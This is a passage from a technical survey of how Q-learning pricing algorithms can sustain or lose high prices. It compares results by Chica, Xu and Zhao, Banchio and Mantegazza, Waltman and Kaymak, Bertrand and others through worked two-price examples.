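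This bound is also crude, because it counts only one of 256 sequences of draws. Firms that both price low in the first period and high in the next three also lock in the high price. The sequences that end with two periods of joint high pricing and meet both conditions at the deadline have a total probability of about 5.7 percent. That is almost ten times the bound, and it still omits other ways of locking in the high price. The bound shrinks quickly with more prices, because each firm's first two draws always give every price equal probability. For two firms and 15 prices, it cannot exceed 1 in 50,625.

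Chica and colleagues stress that they are comparing two lower bounds, and either probability may be far above its bound. The higher bound for the high price therefore does not show that cooperation is more likely. In the textbook market with identical products, the method gives no bound for the competitive price. Firms that sell at cost earn nothing, so every Q-value stays at zero and the competitive price's value never rises above the others.

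The all-zero run is also a poor description of the standard simulations, because long exploration there makes the firms try every price, including the undercuts, many times. High prices in those simulations must therefore occur because the firms tried undercutting and found it unrewarding, or tried it too seldom or at the wrong time to value it correctly.

### What the firms would do after an undercut

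Lock-in fixes only what the firms do after joint high pricing. How they would respond to an undercut depends on their Q-values in the other states, which play no longer reaches. Chica and colleagues describe three possible strategies. For each, they assume that the last exploratory prices were cooperative and that both conditions hold, with the level condition tightened to a strict inequality.

| Learned strategy | After both priced high | After both priced low | After different prices | Subgame perfect in the two-price game? |
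|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional high pricing | High | High | High | No |
| Grim trigger | High | Low | Low | If δ ≥ 0.25 |
| Stepwise increase, with one step | High | High | Low | If δ ≥ 1/3 |

Firms price high unconditionally, a pattern called naive collusion, when the high price has the highest Q-value in every state. This is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, but the firms keep the high price forever if their learned values for undercutting are too low. Something similar may happen with neural networks, where one adjustment changes the prices for many states. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) suggests that such learners may generalize high prices to many states because those prices were profitable on the path they followed, without learning to punish deviations.

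For grim trigger, a firm's table must rank the low price first in every state except "both priced high". The resulting strategies are subgame perfect if δ reaches the usual threshold, but the price can stay high even when δ is lower. At δ = 0.2, firms keep cooperating if their tables still contain zero for the undercut, even though the punishment would be too weak to deter a firm that knew the true values.

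Stepwise increases take their full form only when there are more than two prices. After a deviation, all firms charge the Nash price, then raise their prices together through a fixed series until they reach the cooperative price. Any mismatch on the way sends them back to the Nash price. Chica and colleagues show which rankings produce this pattern but do not prove that it is an equilibrium. With only two prices, there is a single step and the strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which gives the threshold of 1/3 in the table.

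The punishment lasts longer if prices take more steps to climb back to the cooperative level. Suppose there is one intermediate step, at which each firm earns 7. Undercutting the cooperative price then costs a firm 6 in the next period and 3 in the one after, so it is deterred if 6δ + 3δ² ≥ 2, or when δ is at least about 0.29. To establish a full equilibrium, we would also have to rule out undercutting at the intermediate price, which depends on profits the example does not specify.

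The all-zero run produces none of these strategies. In most states both firms' Q-values are still zero, so after a forced undercut they would choose their next prices at random. Chica and colleagues say that such firms never learn that undercutting is profitable, but in this example whether it is profitable depends on δ. Suppose that learning stops, that the rival breaks ties at random in each period, and that play began from the state in which both firms had priced low. At δ = 0.9, the best plan that starts with an undercut is worth 98.7, less than the 100 from cooperating, because the rival's random response is punishment enough. At δ = 0.1, undercutting is worth 12.9 and cooperating only 11.1, although the Q-value of the undercut is zero at both values of δ.

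### Incomplete learning and self-confirming equilibrium

Economists studied sellers who stop learning too soon long before pricing algorithms existed. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know demand and can learn about a price only by charging it. The title refers to a gambler who faces two slot machines with unknown odds and must decide how long to keep trying both. Even a seller who experiments optimally may settle on the less profitable price, an outcome known as incomplete learning.

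Experimenting costs money, so it can be reasonable to stop. Suppose a seller earns 10 a period at a familiar price. A new price would earn either 12 or 4, and one trial would reveal which. At δ = 0.9, a success adds 2 in every period, for a discounted total of 20, and a failure costs 6 once. The trial is worthwhile only if the seller puts the chance of success above 23 percent. A seller who puts it at 20 percent never tries the new price, so doesn't find out whether it is better. When sales are partly random, a seller may also try the better price, have a run of bad luck and abandon it.

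Chica and colleagues cite Rothschild's result as a precedent for their own. The Q-learner, however, stops experimenting on a schedule set by the programmer, without weighing the cost of another experiment against what it might learn. It also faces a rival whose reactions matter, while Rothschild's seller faces only unknown demand. Such reactions can discourage experiments. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller often finds it best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

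In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define a related game-theoretic concept for players who respond to one another. Each player's strategy must be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others. These beliefs must be correct about everything that happens along the path of play, but they may be wrong about what would happen elsewhere. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do.

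Suppose each firm believes that its rival follows grim trigger, but both would in fact price high whatever happened. Each expects 48 from undercutting and 100 from cooperating, so each cooperates. Each correctly predicts that the other will price high, and because neither undercuts, neither learns that the other would not retaliate. The high price is therefore self-confirming at δ = 0.9, even though either firm could earn 120 by undercutting in every period. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs about events off the path of play "superstitions".

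The comparison with Q-learning is limited because a player in a self-confirming equilibrium knows its own profits. A firm that correctly expects its rival to price high today knows that an undercut will earn 12 now and that it can secure at least 4 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, it must therefore value undercutting at 48 or more, whatever it believes about the rival. At δ = 0.2, the minimum is 13, which already exceeds the 12.5 from cooperating, so the high price cannot be self-confirming for such a player. A Q-learner doesn't know its profits in this way, and the undercut's value in its table can be zero, which no belief about the rival would justify. It can therefore stay at the high price at discount factors where even a firm with the most pessimistic beliefs would undercut.

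## Learners without memory

A memoryless firm cannot follow grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, because both depend on past prices. When neither firm can condition on the past, the only equilibrium of the two-price game, at any discount factor, is for both firms to price low in every period. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, study learners without memory because this simplifies the analysis, and note that cooperation seems hardest to achieve in this setting. Memoryless Q-learners nevertheless often cooperate in simulations, so something other than the threat of punishment must sustain their cooperation. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, describe Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusive behavior without any punishment mechanism.

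### What a firm learns from an undercut

Suppose both firms have priced high for so long that the high price's Q-value has reached R/(1 − δ). One firm now undercuts while its rival still prices high. The firm earns T. The update adds δ times the highest Q-value in its table, which is still the high price's. The estimate for the undercut is therefore

T + δR/(1 − δ)

The value of the high price is R + δR/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth T − R more, whatever the discount factor. In the deterrence inequality, T − R ≤ δ(W − W′), a memoryless update makes W′ equal to W, so the right-hand side is zero and does not offset the gain.

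If the firm tries the undercut often enough and its rival does not change, the undercut's Q-value will therefore overtake the high price's. The discount factor affects how many tries this takes. The gain T − R stays the same while the Q-values themselves grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), so at a high δ a small gain has to show up in very large numbers. Let D be the initial shortfall of the undercut's Q-value below the high price's. Each try closes a fraction α of the distance to the target, and the undercut ranks first after n tries once

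(1 − α)ⁿ × (D + T − R) < T − R

The table applies this to the running example, where α = 0.15 and the undercut's value starts at 60 percent of the high price's.

| δ | Value of the high price | Target for the undercut | Starting value of the undercut | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 102 | 60 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 600 | 33 |

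The increase comes entirely from the larger shortfall. If the undercut's learned value started 4 below the high price's at every δ, 7 tries would always be enough. With two prices and ε = 0.001, a firm tries the low price about once in 2,000 periods, so 19 tries take about 38,000 periods.

### How both firms come to undervalue the undercut

The high price can last even that long only if the Q-value of undercutting has already fallen below that of the high price. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes this to simultaneous experimentation and inertia in learning. On this account, the learning process produces both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and the punishments do not cause the high prices.

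The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose both firms choose prices at random for a long time, with δ = 0.9. The low price earns (12 + 4)/2 = 8 on average, and the high price earns 6.5. Ignoring random variation, the low price's Q-value settles at 80 and the high price's at 6.5 + 0.9 × 80 = 78.5, so each firm correctly learns to rank the low price first.

Exploration now stops. Both firms charge the low price, and each earns 4, down from an average of 8 against a randomly pricing rival. At α = 0.15, the low price's Q-value falls from 80 to 79.4, then 78.8, then 78.2. This is below the high price's Q-value of 78.5, so both firms switch to the high price in the same period. Each then earns 10, and the high price's Q-value climbs towards 100. The low price's Q-value stays at 78.2 because neither firm charges the low price again.

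The same switch takes three periods at δ = 0. The discount factor matters more if experiments resume later. The learner would then have to undercut an unchanged rival sixteen times at δ = 0.9 before the low price ranked first again, compared with seven times at δ = 0.

The firms reach the high price because both tables change together. If one firm had stopped exploring before the other arrived, their tables would differ. Lambin studies such a case, in which the incumbent explores only until a second firm enters, and then only the entrant explores. Xu and Zhao report that prices in this case converge to the Nash level.

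### Which prices survive rare experiments

Xu and Zhao prove two results for a class of games that includes the two-price game and the textbook market with identical products. In these games, two firms choose from a finite list of prices. The firm with the higher price earns the same low profit however far its rival undercuts it. Both firms earn more when their common price is higher, but at every common price except the lowest, either can earn more by undercutting the other. The lowest price is the only Nash price. Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with slightly different products, which is outside this class, though Xu and Zhao say a companion paper extends their analysis to such markets.

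Their first result is that firms that never explore eventually settle on a common price and stay there, whatever their starting tables. This can be any price on the list. The tables then form an absorbing state. In both tables, the common price has its true value (the profit each firm earns when both charge it, divided by 1 − δ), and every other price has a lower Q-value. In the two-price game, for example, the firms stay at the high price if its Q-value is 100 in both tables and the low price's Q-value is below 100. This is the memoryless counterpart of the lock-in result of Chica and colleagues.

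The second result adds a small constant exploration rate, so the firms eventually leave every absorbing state. An absorbing state is stochastically stable if the firms still spend a positive share of their time there in the long run as the exploration rate approaches zero. Xu and Zhao prove that only one state is stochastically stable, and that in this state both firms charge the Nash price.

In the running example at δ = 0.9, both tables in this Nash state contain 40 for the low price and 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39 for the high price. If one firm tries the high price alone, it earns 3 and its estimate is again 39, so its table does not change. Its rival earns 12 that period and raises its Q-value for the low price to 41.2, which then drifts back to 40. A single experiment therefore does not move the firms away from the low price.

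If both firms happen to try the high price in the same period, each earns 10. With α = 0.15, the high price's Q-value rises to

0.85 × 39 + 0.15 × (10 + 36) = 40.05

This is just above 40, so both firms switch to the high price. The firms therefore leave the Nash state only if both experiment at once, while experiments by one firm at a time are enough to undermine the high price. At ε = 0.01, one of the firms undercuts about once in 100 periods, but both try the high price together only once in 40,000. At ε = 0.001, these events happen about once in 1,000 periods and once in 4 million. As ε shrinks, joint experiments become rarer relative to undercuts without limit. When ε is small enough, the firms therefore spend almost all their time at the low price, even if it takes a long series of separate undercuts to bring the high price down.

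### Why undercutting can be reversed

This argument requires a route from every collusive state to the Nash state that never needs two experiments at once. Q-learners may return to a high price before they complete the obvious route, in which a firm undercuts, its rival loses sales and undercuts in turn, and so on down to the lowest price. Suppose that α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, and that both firms have a Q-value of 100 for the high price. After many undercuts, firm A's Q-value for the low price has reached 100.1, while firm B's is 99.

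| Period | A charges | B charges | A's Q-values afterwards | B's Q-values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | High | High 100, low 100.4 | High 98.95, low 99 |
| 2 | Low | Low | High 100, low 99.5 | High 98.95, low 98.1 |
| 3 | High | High | High 100, low 99.5 | High 98.97, low 98.1 |

In period 1, A profits from undercutting, and B's Q-value for the high price falls below its Q-value for the low one. In period 2, both price low and earn only 4. The high price then has the higher Q-value for both firms again, so they return to it together. Xu and Zhao call this a bilateral rebound.

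These are the prices that two firms playing win-stay, lose-shift would charge after an undercut, although neither firm here remembers what the other did. B's low price has the effect of a punishment: over the first two periods A earns 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6, compared with 19 if it had kept pricing high. But this effect depends on B's Q-values. If B had started with a Q-value of 60 for the low price, it would have kept pricing high for 57 periods, and A would have earned 12 in each of them.

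After a rebound, the firms charge the same prices as before, so a proof that tracked only prices might not rule out an endless cycle. Xu and Zhao track the Q-values instead. While a price is greedy, the firm updates only that price's Q-value, so it abandons the price only if that Q-value falls below another, unchanged one. The Q-value of A's low price, for example, was 100.1 when A adopted the price and 99.5 when A abandoned it. Every rebound therefore leaves some low price with a lower Q-value than it had when the firm switched to it.

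The proof then follows a path on which only one firm experiments. That firm's undercuts start new rounds of price cutting. The other firm never experiments, so nothing restores its Q-values after each rebound lowers them. Eventually, all its prices above the Nash price have Q-values below the value of charging the Nash price forever. From then on it always charges the Nash price, and its rival learns to do the same.

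To show that this path cannot loop, Xu and Zhao rank the absorbing states. The ranking first compares the non-experimenting firm's Q-values for the lowest prices, then the common price, and finally the experimenting firm's Q-value for the price it should try next. From every collusive state, a single experiment can lead to a state closer to the Nash state. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so there are only finitely many states and the path must end. With constant epsilon-greedy exploration, a long enough run of experiments by one firm alone will eventually happen by chance, but this may take an extremely long time.

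### How exploration slows the fall

When both firms experiment, they can also restore the Q-values that earlier rebounds reduced. The example can include a third price, a deep cut that earns only 6 while the rival prices high. Charging this price forever would be worth 60 if the rival never reacted. But after a single experiment the firm expects to return to the high price, so it estimates the value of the deep cut as 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96. Repeated experiments raise the Q-value of this unprofitable price towards 96.

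Xu and Zhao call this inflation, and split the update into two parts to isolate it:

change in Q-value = α(1 − δ) × (profit/(1 − δ) − Q) + αδ × (highest Q-value − Q)

The first part moves the Q-value towards what the price would be worth if the firm earned the same profit in every period. The second moves it towards the highest Q-value in the table. If the price is itself greedy, the second part is zero. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, the two rates are 0.015 and 0.135. An experiment with a deep cut whose Q-value is 70 changes that value by

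0.015 × (60 − 70) + 0.135 × (100 − 70) = 3.9

If the firm later adopts the deep cut as its greedy price and still earns 6, the firm needs 22 periods to undo the effect of this one experiment.

Inflated Q-values delay convergence because they make low prices look better than they are. The firms cut to such a price, earn less than its Q-value predicted, and raise their prices again. Experiments with profitable undercuts start the firms toward the Nash price, while experiments with unprofitable prices undo some of the progress. Xu and Zhao therefore model the distance to the Nash state as a random walk in which each experiment moves the firms one step closer with probability p, moves them one step further away with probability q, and otherwise leaves them where they are.

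The expected number of experiments before the firms reach the Nash state depends heavily on the balance between p and q. For a walk of 20 steps with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, Xu and Zhao's formula gives 180. Swapping the two probabilities raises this to about 99,500. With 40 steps, the figures are 380 and about 332 million. The time grows roughly in proportion to the walk's length when the walk tends towards the Nash state, but exponentially when it tends away.

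A higher discount factor slows convergence to the Nash state in two ways. It lowers α(1 − δ), which makes each round of erosion smaller and so lengthens the walk. It also raises αδ, which strengthens inflation and pushes the walk away from the Nash state. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, where two firms sell identical products at any of 100 prices and experiment with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per period, convergence time rises faster than exponentially with δ. Ordinary simulations with high discount factors therefore end long before the firms reach the Nash price.

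In the same market, Xu and Zhao changed which prices the firms could try. If at least one firm never experimented with unprofitable prices, the walk tended towards the Nash state and the firms reached it in a manageable time. This is good evidence that such experiments cause the delay, because the market and the update rule stayed the same. The random walk is a simplification that Xu and Zhao fitted to simulated convergence times. It assumes that α(1 − δ) alone determines the length and that αδ and the type of exploration determine the probabilities. It still predicted convergence times well for parameter values that they had not used in the fitting.

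The effect of the learning rate α on convergence time depends on δ. Lowering α makes the walk longer, because firms learn less from each profit, but it also weakens inflation. At δ = 0.75, as α falls, convergence time first rises, then drops sharply when the walk begins to tend towards the Nash state, then rises again as the walk keeps getting longer. At δ = 0.5 and 0.25, the walk is still short when its direction changes, so lowering α always slows convergence.

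### When undercutting gains very little

In the two-price game, undercutting a rival that prices high is always profitable, so there is no deep cut to inflate. Xu and Zhao still find very slow convergence there when the gain is small. In their version, two players each hold 2 dollars and may put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. In the notation used here, R = 2g, T = 2 + g, P = 2 and S = g. The gain from undercutting is 2 − g, which shrinks as g rises.

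At g = 1.87, with α = 0.005 and an exploration rate of 10⁻⁵, the players eventually settled on the equivalent of the low price. Undercutting gained them only 7 percent of the difference between R and S, or $0.13 on top of $3.74 (3.5 percent). A small gain is therefore enough to end cooperation eventually, as the theorem implies.

Convergence takes much longer, however. Xu and Zhao explain that an undercut with a very small gain affects learning almost like an unprofitable experiment. The learning target after such an undercut is only slightly above the value of cooperating, while a period of joint low prices costs far more than the undercut gains. At g = 1.6 and α = 0.05, raising δ to 0.99 lengthened convergence only modestly. At α = 0.15, the same change made the walk tend away from the Nash state, and convergence time rose sharply. The payoff gap and the discount factor therefore affect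 how long memoryless learners keep prices high, although no threat is involved.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) reach a different conclusion about the pool game, which comes from their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They argue that memoryless learners can cooperate most of the time indefinitely, even though they keep experimenting. In their simulations with g = 1.8, ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the players mostly cooperated, with short, irregular spells of joint defection.

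Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. While both firms price high, experiments with the low price gradually raise its Q-value until one firm switches to it. The other firm soon follows, because pricing high alone is costly. Both then learn quickly that low prices bring little profit, but they hardly ever try the high price, so its Q-value still reflects the profits from earlier cooperation. Both therefore return to the high price at about the same time, and neither learns how poorly it does against a low-priced rival. The three-period rebound above is one such cycle.

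To analyse these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza make the updates ever smaller and more frequent. The random path of the Q-values then approaches a smooth path whose direction is the average update. They also assume that both players start with identical tables, which then remain identical on the smooth path. If ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

there are two possible long-run outcomes, depending on the starting values. One is joint defection. In the other, both actions have the same Q-value, and the players divide their time between joint cooperation and joint defection, with cooperation taking up at least half. Above this rate, only defection remains. The table gives the limit for three values of g, along with the predicted share of time spent cooperating in the second outcome when ε = 0.1.

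| g | R | T | Gain T − R | Exploration rate that rules out cooperation | Time spent cooperating at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 67% | 99% |

A smaller gain from undercutting therefore makes cooperation more robust and more frequent. The discount factor affects neither column, because it multiplies the long-run Q-values by 1/(1 − δ) but leaves the balance between the two actions unchanged.

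### Where the two accounts disagree

Xu and Zhao's theorem is consistent with this result because the two papers take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza hold the exploration rate fixed and let the learning rate approach zero, while Xu and Zhao do the reverse. Simulations use positive values for both rates, so the dispute is about which limit describes them better.

Xu and Zhao tested the continuous-time predictions in the pool game and found three discrepancies. Less exploration should produce more cooperation, but when they cut ε from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵, cooperation became less frequent for g up to 1.6. The discount factor should make no difference, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation over the same range of g. A smaller learning rate should bring the simulations closer to the theory, but when they reduced α from 0.05 to 0.005, cooperation appeared only when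 g exceeded about 1.8.

They attribute these gaps to chance differences between the players. On the smooth path, both players receive the same average update, so their tables never diverge. In a simulation, one player happens to experiment before the other, and these differences can build up until the players no longer switch together. Once they reach joint defection, they rarely leave it.

The learning-rate test is weaker evidence about the continuous-time theory than the other discrepancies suggest. Xu and Zhao ran it at ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.99, so even with α = 0.005 the high price's Q-value closes more than 99 percent of any gap during the roughly 100,000 periods between one firm's experiments. The continuous-time approximation requires many experiments while the Q-values barely change, so these runs are much closer to Xu and Zhao's own limit. The discount-factor test is stronger evidence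 against the theory because it uses the same ε and α as Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations.

Assuming identical tables is a weakness of the continuous-time result, because it excludes the differences that Xu and Zhao consider decisive. Banchio and Mantegazza examine unequal starting values in an appendix. The Q-values then move chaotically but stay near a point where both actions look equally good, so coupling can survive some asymmetry, at least for a time. Together, the two accounts suggest that coupling explains how cooperation recovers from individual undercuts, while Xu and Zhao's theorem describes what happens if small, constant exploration continues long enough.

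### Exploration that avoids bad prices

The theorem requires that, as ε shrinks, all experiments become rare at the same rate. Softmax exploration violates this condition, because a firm is less likely to try a price the further its Q-value lies below the highest one. Waltman and Kaymak showed how much this matters in an earlier analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. They set α = 1 and δ = 0, so the Q-value of each price is the profit the firm earned the last time it charged that price.

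In the running example, two firms at rest at the high price each have Q-values of 10 for the high price and 4 for the low one. One undercut ends cooperation. The undercutter earns 12 and its rival 3, so in the next period both price low and earn 4. The undercutter then returns to the high price, but its rival stays low because it earned only 3 when it last priced high. After one more period, both firms have Q-values of 3 for the high price and 4 for the low one, and both stay low. Cooperation can resume only if both try the high price in the same period.

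With epsilon-greedy exploration, one experiment is far more likely than two at once, so the firms spend nearly all their time at the low price. With softmax, the size of the gaps also counts. To leave the high price, one firm must choose a price that looks worse by R − P = 6. To leave the low price, both must choose one that looks worse by P − S = 1. Waltman and Kaymak prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the firms converge to cooperation if

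R − P > 2(P − S)

and to the low price if the inequality is reversed. Here 6 is greater than 2, so they cooperate. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance that either firm undercuts from the high price is about 1 in 81,000 per period. The chance that both firms try the high price from the low one is about 1 in 70.

The condition does not include T, the profit from undercutting, because the undercutter's high profit lasts only until its next low price and so affects neither gap. The condition also excludes δ, which Waltman and Kaymak set to zero. Their firms give no weight to the future, so deterrence cannot explain why they cooperate. Their experiments suggest that the result is fairly robust when α is below 1 and exploration is more frequent.

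Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, extends the analysis to other learning rates and derives a formula that predicts from the learning rate and the payoffs whether players learn to cooperate or defect. According to Xu and Zhao, the paper shows that cooperation can be stochastically stable under softmax exploration in some cases. Their own theorem doesn't cover softmax, but they expect it to favour collusion in general, because firms hardly ever try low prices that have very low Q-values. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, find a related effect in a model of learners that remember past play, where exploration that falls as payoffs rise can make collusive outcomes stochastically stable.

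Even where cooperation is stable in this sense, a single mistake can interrupt it. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017) describe their earlier analysis, which gave a condition on payoffs and learning parameters that helps memoryless Q-learners cooperate. There they assumed that cooperation was fragile and that one unlucky defection would lead to more. In Waltman and Kaymak's model, cooperation lasts because such defections are very rare and the firms recover from them quickly.

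### Updating the prices a firm did not charge

All of these mechanisms depend on asynchronous updating, under which a firm can keep undervaluing the undercut while it rarely tries it. A synchronous learner instead updates its estimated value of every price in every period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

Suppose both firms use synchronous updating with α = 0.15, and their learned values start at 100 for the high price and 60 for the low price. As long as both price high, each firm updates the high price's value with a profit of 10 and the low price's value with a profit of 12. The continuation value is the same for both prices, so it cancels out of the comparison. After 19 periods, the low price's value exceeds the high price's. The asynchronous learner in the earlier table needed 19 experiments, or about 38,000 periods at ε = 0.001.

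A rebound cannot follow either. Once both firms price low, each compares a profit of 4 from the low price with the 3 it would have earned from the high price, so the low price keeps the higher learned value. Xu and Zhao prove that in their class of games, synchronous learners reach the Nash state from any starting tables, even without exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza similarly conclude that if a learner updates all its actions at the same speed and one action is always best, the learner comes to prefer that action whatever its opponents do, provided all players keep exploring. The two theories therefore agree that synchronous updating is a remedy, though they disagree about how long cooperation lasts without it.

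In earlier simulations, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (*Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*) compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in firms that gave no weight to future profits. The synchronous learners priced competitively, while the asynchronous learners could end up close to the monopoly price. A firm that ignores future profits has no reason to fear retaliation, so the result is strong evidence that high prices alone do not show that firms are deterred from undercutting.

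To update prices it did not charge, a firm must know or estimate what those prices would have earned, which requires some knowledge of demand and of its rival's price. Even partial knowledge may help. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) reports that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous learners changes their prices significantly. But more information does not always make markets more competitive. Xu and Zhao cite a study by Decarolis and colleagues of auctions with three unequal bidders, in which synchronous updating made bidding less competitive. That auction has several equilibria, and Xu and Zhao's theorem does not establish which one the learners will reach.

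## Learners that remember the last round

When a memory-one learner undercuts, play moves to a state in which the last prices differed, and its rival can respond with a low price. The difference W − W′ in the deterrence inequality can therefore be positive, whereas it is zero for a memoryless learner.

The two-price game is small enough to check every strategy such a learner can use. A strategy sets one greedy price in each of four states, so there are 16 possible strategies, and two firms can have 256 pairs of strategies.

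### Strategies that reproduce themselves

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) have two learners take turns learning the best reply to the other's fixed strategy. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither learner would change.

They worked through the 16 cases in which both firms use the same strategy. For each one, they computed the true Q-values against a rival using that strategy and checked whether the greedy prices matched the strategy. The strategy of always pricing high fails this check at every δ, because undercutting a rival that never responds is always profitable.

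Three strategies pass the check on true Q-values over a range of discount factors δ. Always pricing low (always defect) passes at every δ. The memory-one version of grim trigger passes if δ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay, lose-shift passes if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). In the running example, these thresholds are 0.25 and 1/3. They match the thresholds in repeated-game theory because checking the true Q-values in every state amounts to the one-shot deviation test.

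Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price, is the best-known strategy to fail. If a firm priced high last period, a tit-for-tat rival will price high this period, whatever the rival itself charged before. Pricing high from now on is worth 100 to the firm. If it instead prices low and then follows tit-for-tat, its profits alternate forever between 12 and 3, which is worth 77.4. The firm should therefore price high, but tit-for-tat requires a low price if the rival's last price was low.

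In *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one…*, Meylahn and Janssen (2021) extended the search to pairs of different strategies and found no further equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma. They also studied the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and the hawk-dove game, where yielding is the best reply to an aggressive opponent. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only equilibrium that can occur in all three games.

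The table gives the true Q-values in the running example at δ = 0.9. Each cell lists the value of the high price, the value of the low price and the gap between them.

| Prices last period | Both always price low | Both follow grim trigger | Both follow win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 39, 40 (gap 1) | 100, 48 (gap 52) | 100, 96.6 (gap 3.4) |
| Both low | 39, 40 (gap 1) | 39, 40 (gap 1) | 100, 96.6 (gap 3.4) |
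| Different | 39, 40 (gap 1) | 39, 40 (gap 1) | 87.6, 94 (gap 6.4) |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, an undercutter earns 12, then 4 while both firms price low, then 10 in every later period. The discounted total is 12 + 3.6 + 81 = 96.6. Grim trigger deters the same undercut far more strongly, because it makes undercutting worth 52 less than keeping the price high.

Grim trigger nevertheless sustains very little cooperation once firms keep experimenting. Joint high pricing ends when either firm tries the low price, and it resumes only when both firms try the high price in the same period. At ε = 0.1, each firm charges its non-greedy price 5 percent of the time, so joint high pricing has about a 90 percent chance of surviving each period and, once it has ended, a 0.25 percent chance of resuming. In the long run, both firms price high in only 2.5 percent of periods. Two firms that follow win-stay,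 lose-shift return to high prices after one period of low prices, and both price high about 82 percent of the time.

Exploration also changes the discount factors at which each strategy is an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, derive the conditions for Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning whose updates account for the learner's own future exploration. In the running example, their formulas give a threshold for win-stay, lose-shift of 0.40 at ε = 0.1, compared with 1/3 without exploration. Grim trigger is an equilibrium only for discount factors between 0.28 and 0.86. Above the upper limit, a firm is so patient that it would rather price high during the punishment, because cooperation resumes if its rival happens to experiment with the high price in the same period.

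### From low prices to win-stay, lose-shift

Learners may never reach an equilibrium that exists. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that in one setting they do. Both learners use a single shared Q-table, an arrangement known as self-play. They have just priced low together, and the table ranks the low price first in every state. Even without exploration, they move to win-stay, lose-shift if the starting values satisfy certain inequalities. In the running example at δ = 0.9, these are:

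- After both priced low, the high price has a Q-value between 40 and 68.4.
- After both priced high, the high price has a Q-value between 68.4 and 100, which also exceeds the low price's Q-value after both priced low.

The figure of 68.4 is the value of alternating for ever between joint low and joint high prices, starting with low.

Suppose α = 0.1. The table starts with values of 60 for the high price and 80 for the low price after both firms have priced low, and 85 and 90 after both have priced high. At first both firms price low and earn 4, so the low price's value falls from 80 towards 40. After 69 periods it drops below 60, and both firms switch to the high price.

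The firms then alternate between high and low prices, because the low price still has the higher Q-value after a round in which both charged the high price. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. Each return to the low price earns only 4, and after two returns its Q-value has fallen from 90 to 84.7. The high price, at 85, now has the higher Q-value after joint high pricing too, so both firms keep charging it and its Q-value rises towards 100.

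The firms would never leave the low price if the first Q-value started below 40, and they could alternate forever if the second started below 68.4. The ceiling of 100 has the same purpose as the level condition of Chica and colleagues.

High starting values are therefore not enough. The rule used by Calvano and colleagues sets the starting values at 65 for the high price and 80 for the low price in every state. With a shared table and no exploration, the firms in the running example would leave the low price but then alternate between the two prices forever, because 65 is below 68.4.

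Bertrand and colleagues suggest setting the starting values by first training the learners while they price at random. In the running example, this gives 78.5 for the high price and 80 for the low one. The 78.5 is too high to satisfy the first inequality, but the updates still lead both firms to the high price, and they stay there from the thirteenth period on. The inequalities are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

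In this theorem, no firm undercuts another, because two learners with one table and no exploration always charge the same price. The entries that would apply after the firms charged different prices therefore keep their starting values, and the retaliation in the final strategy comes from the initial ranking. The firms learned the value of 84.7 for a low price by pricing low together, whereas a real undercut would be worth 96.6. The final strategy is still an equilibrium, because 96.6 is less than the 100 from cooperating, but the firms did not learn to cooperate by being punished.

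A second theorem, which allows exploration, shows that if α and ε are small enough, the learners reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability, within a number of periods proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds the number of experiments in that time and how far each can move a Q-value, so the learners follow nearly the same path as they would without exploration. The proof does not establish that they stay at the high price. Lose-shift also produces alternating prices, so learners that reach it may not cooperate steadily.

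Bertrand and colleagues tested the effect of exploration in the pool game with g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6, running each combination of α and ε 100 times for 2,000 periods. Cooperation was more common when α and ε were both small. No run produced cooperation when each learner chose its non-greedy action 20 percent of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 in the notation used here. A neural-network version also moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift after initial training against a random opponent.

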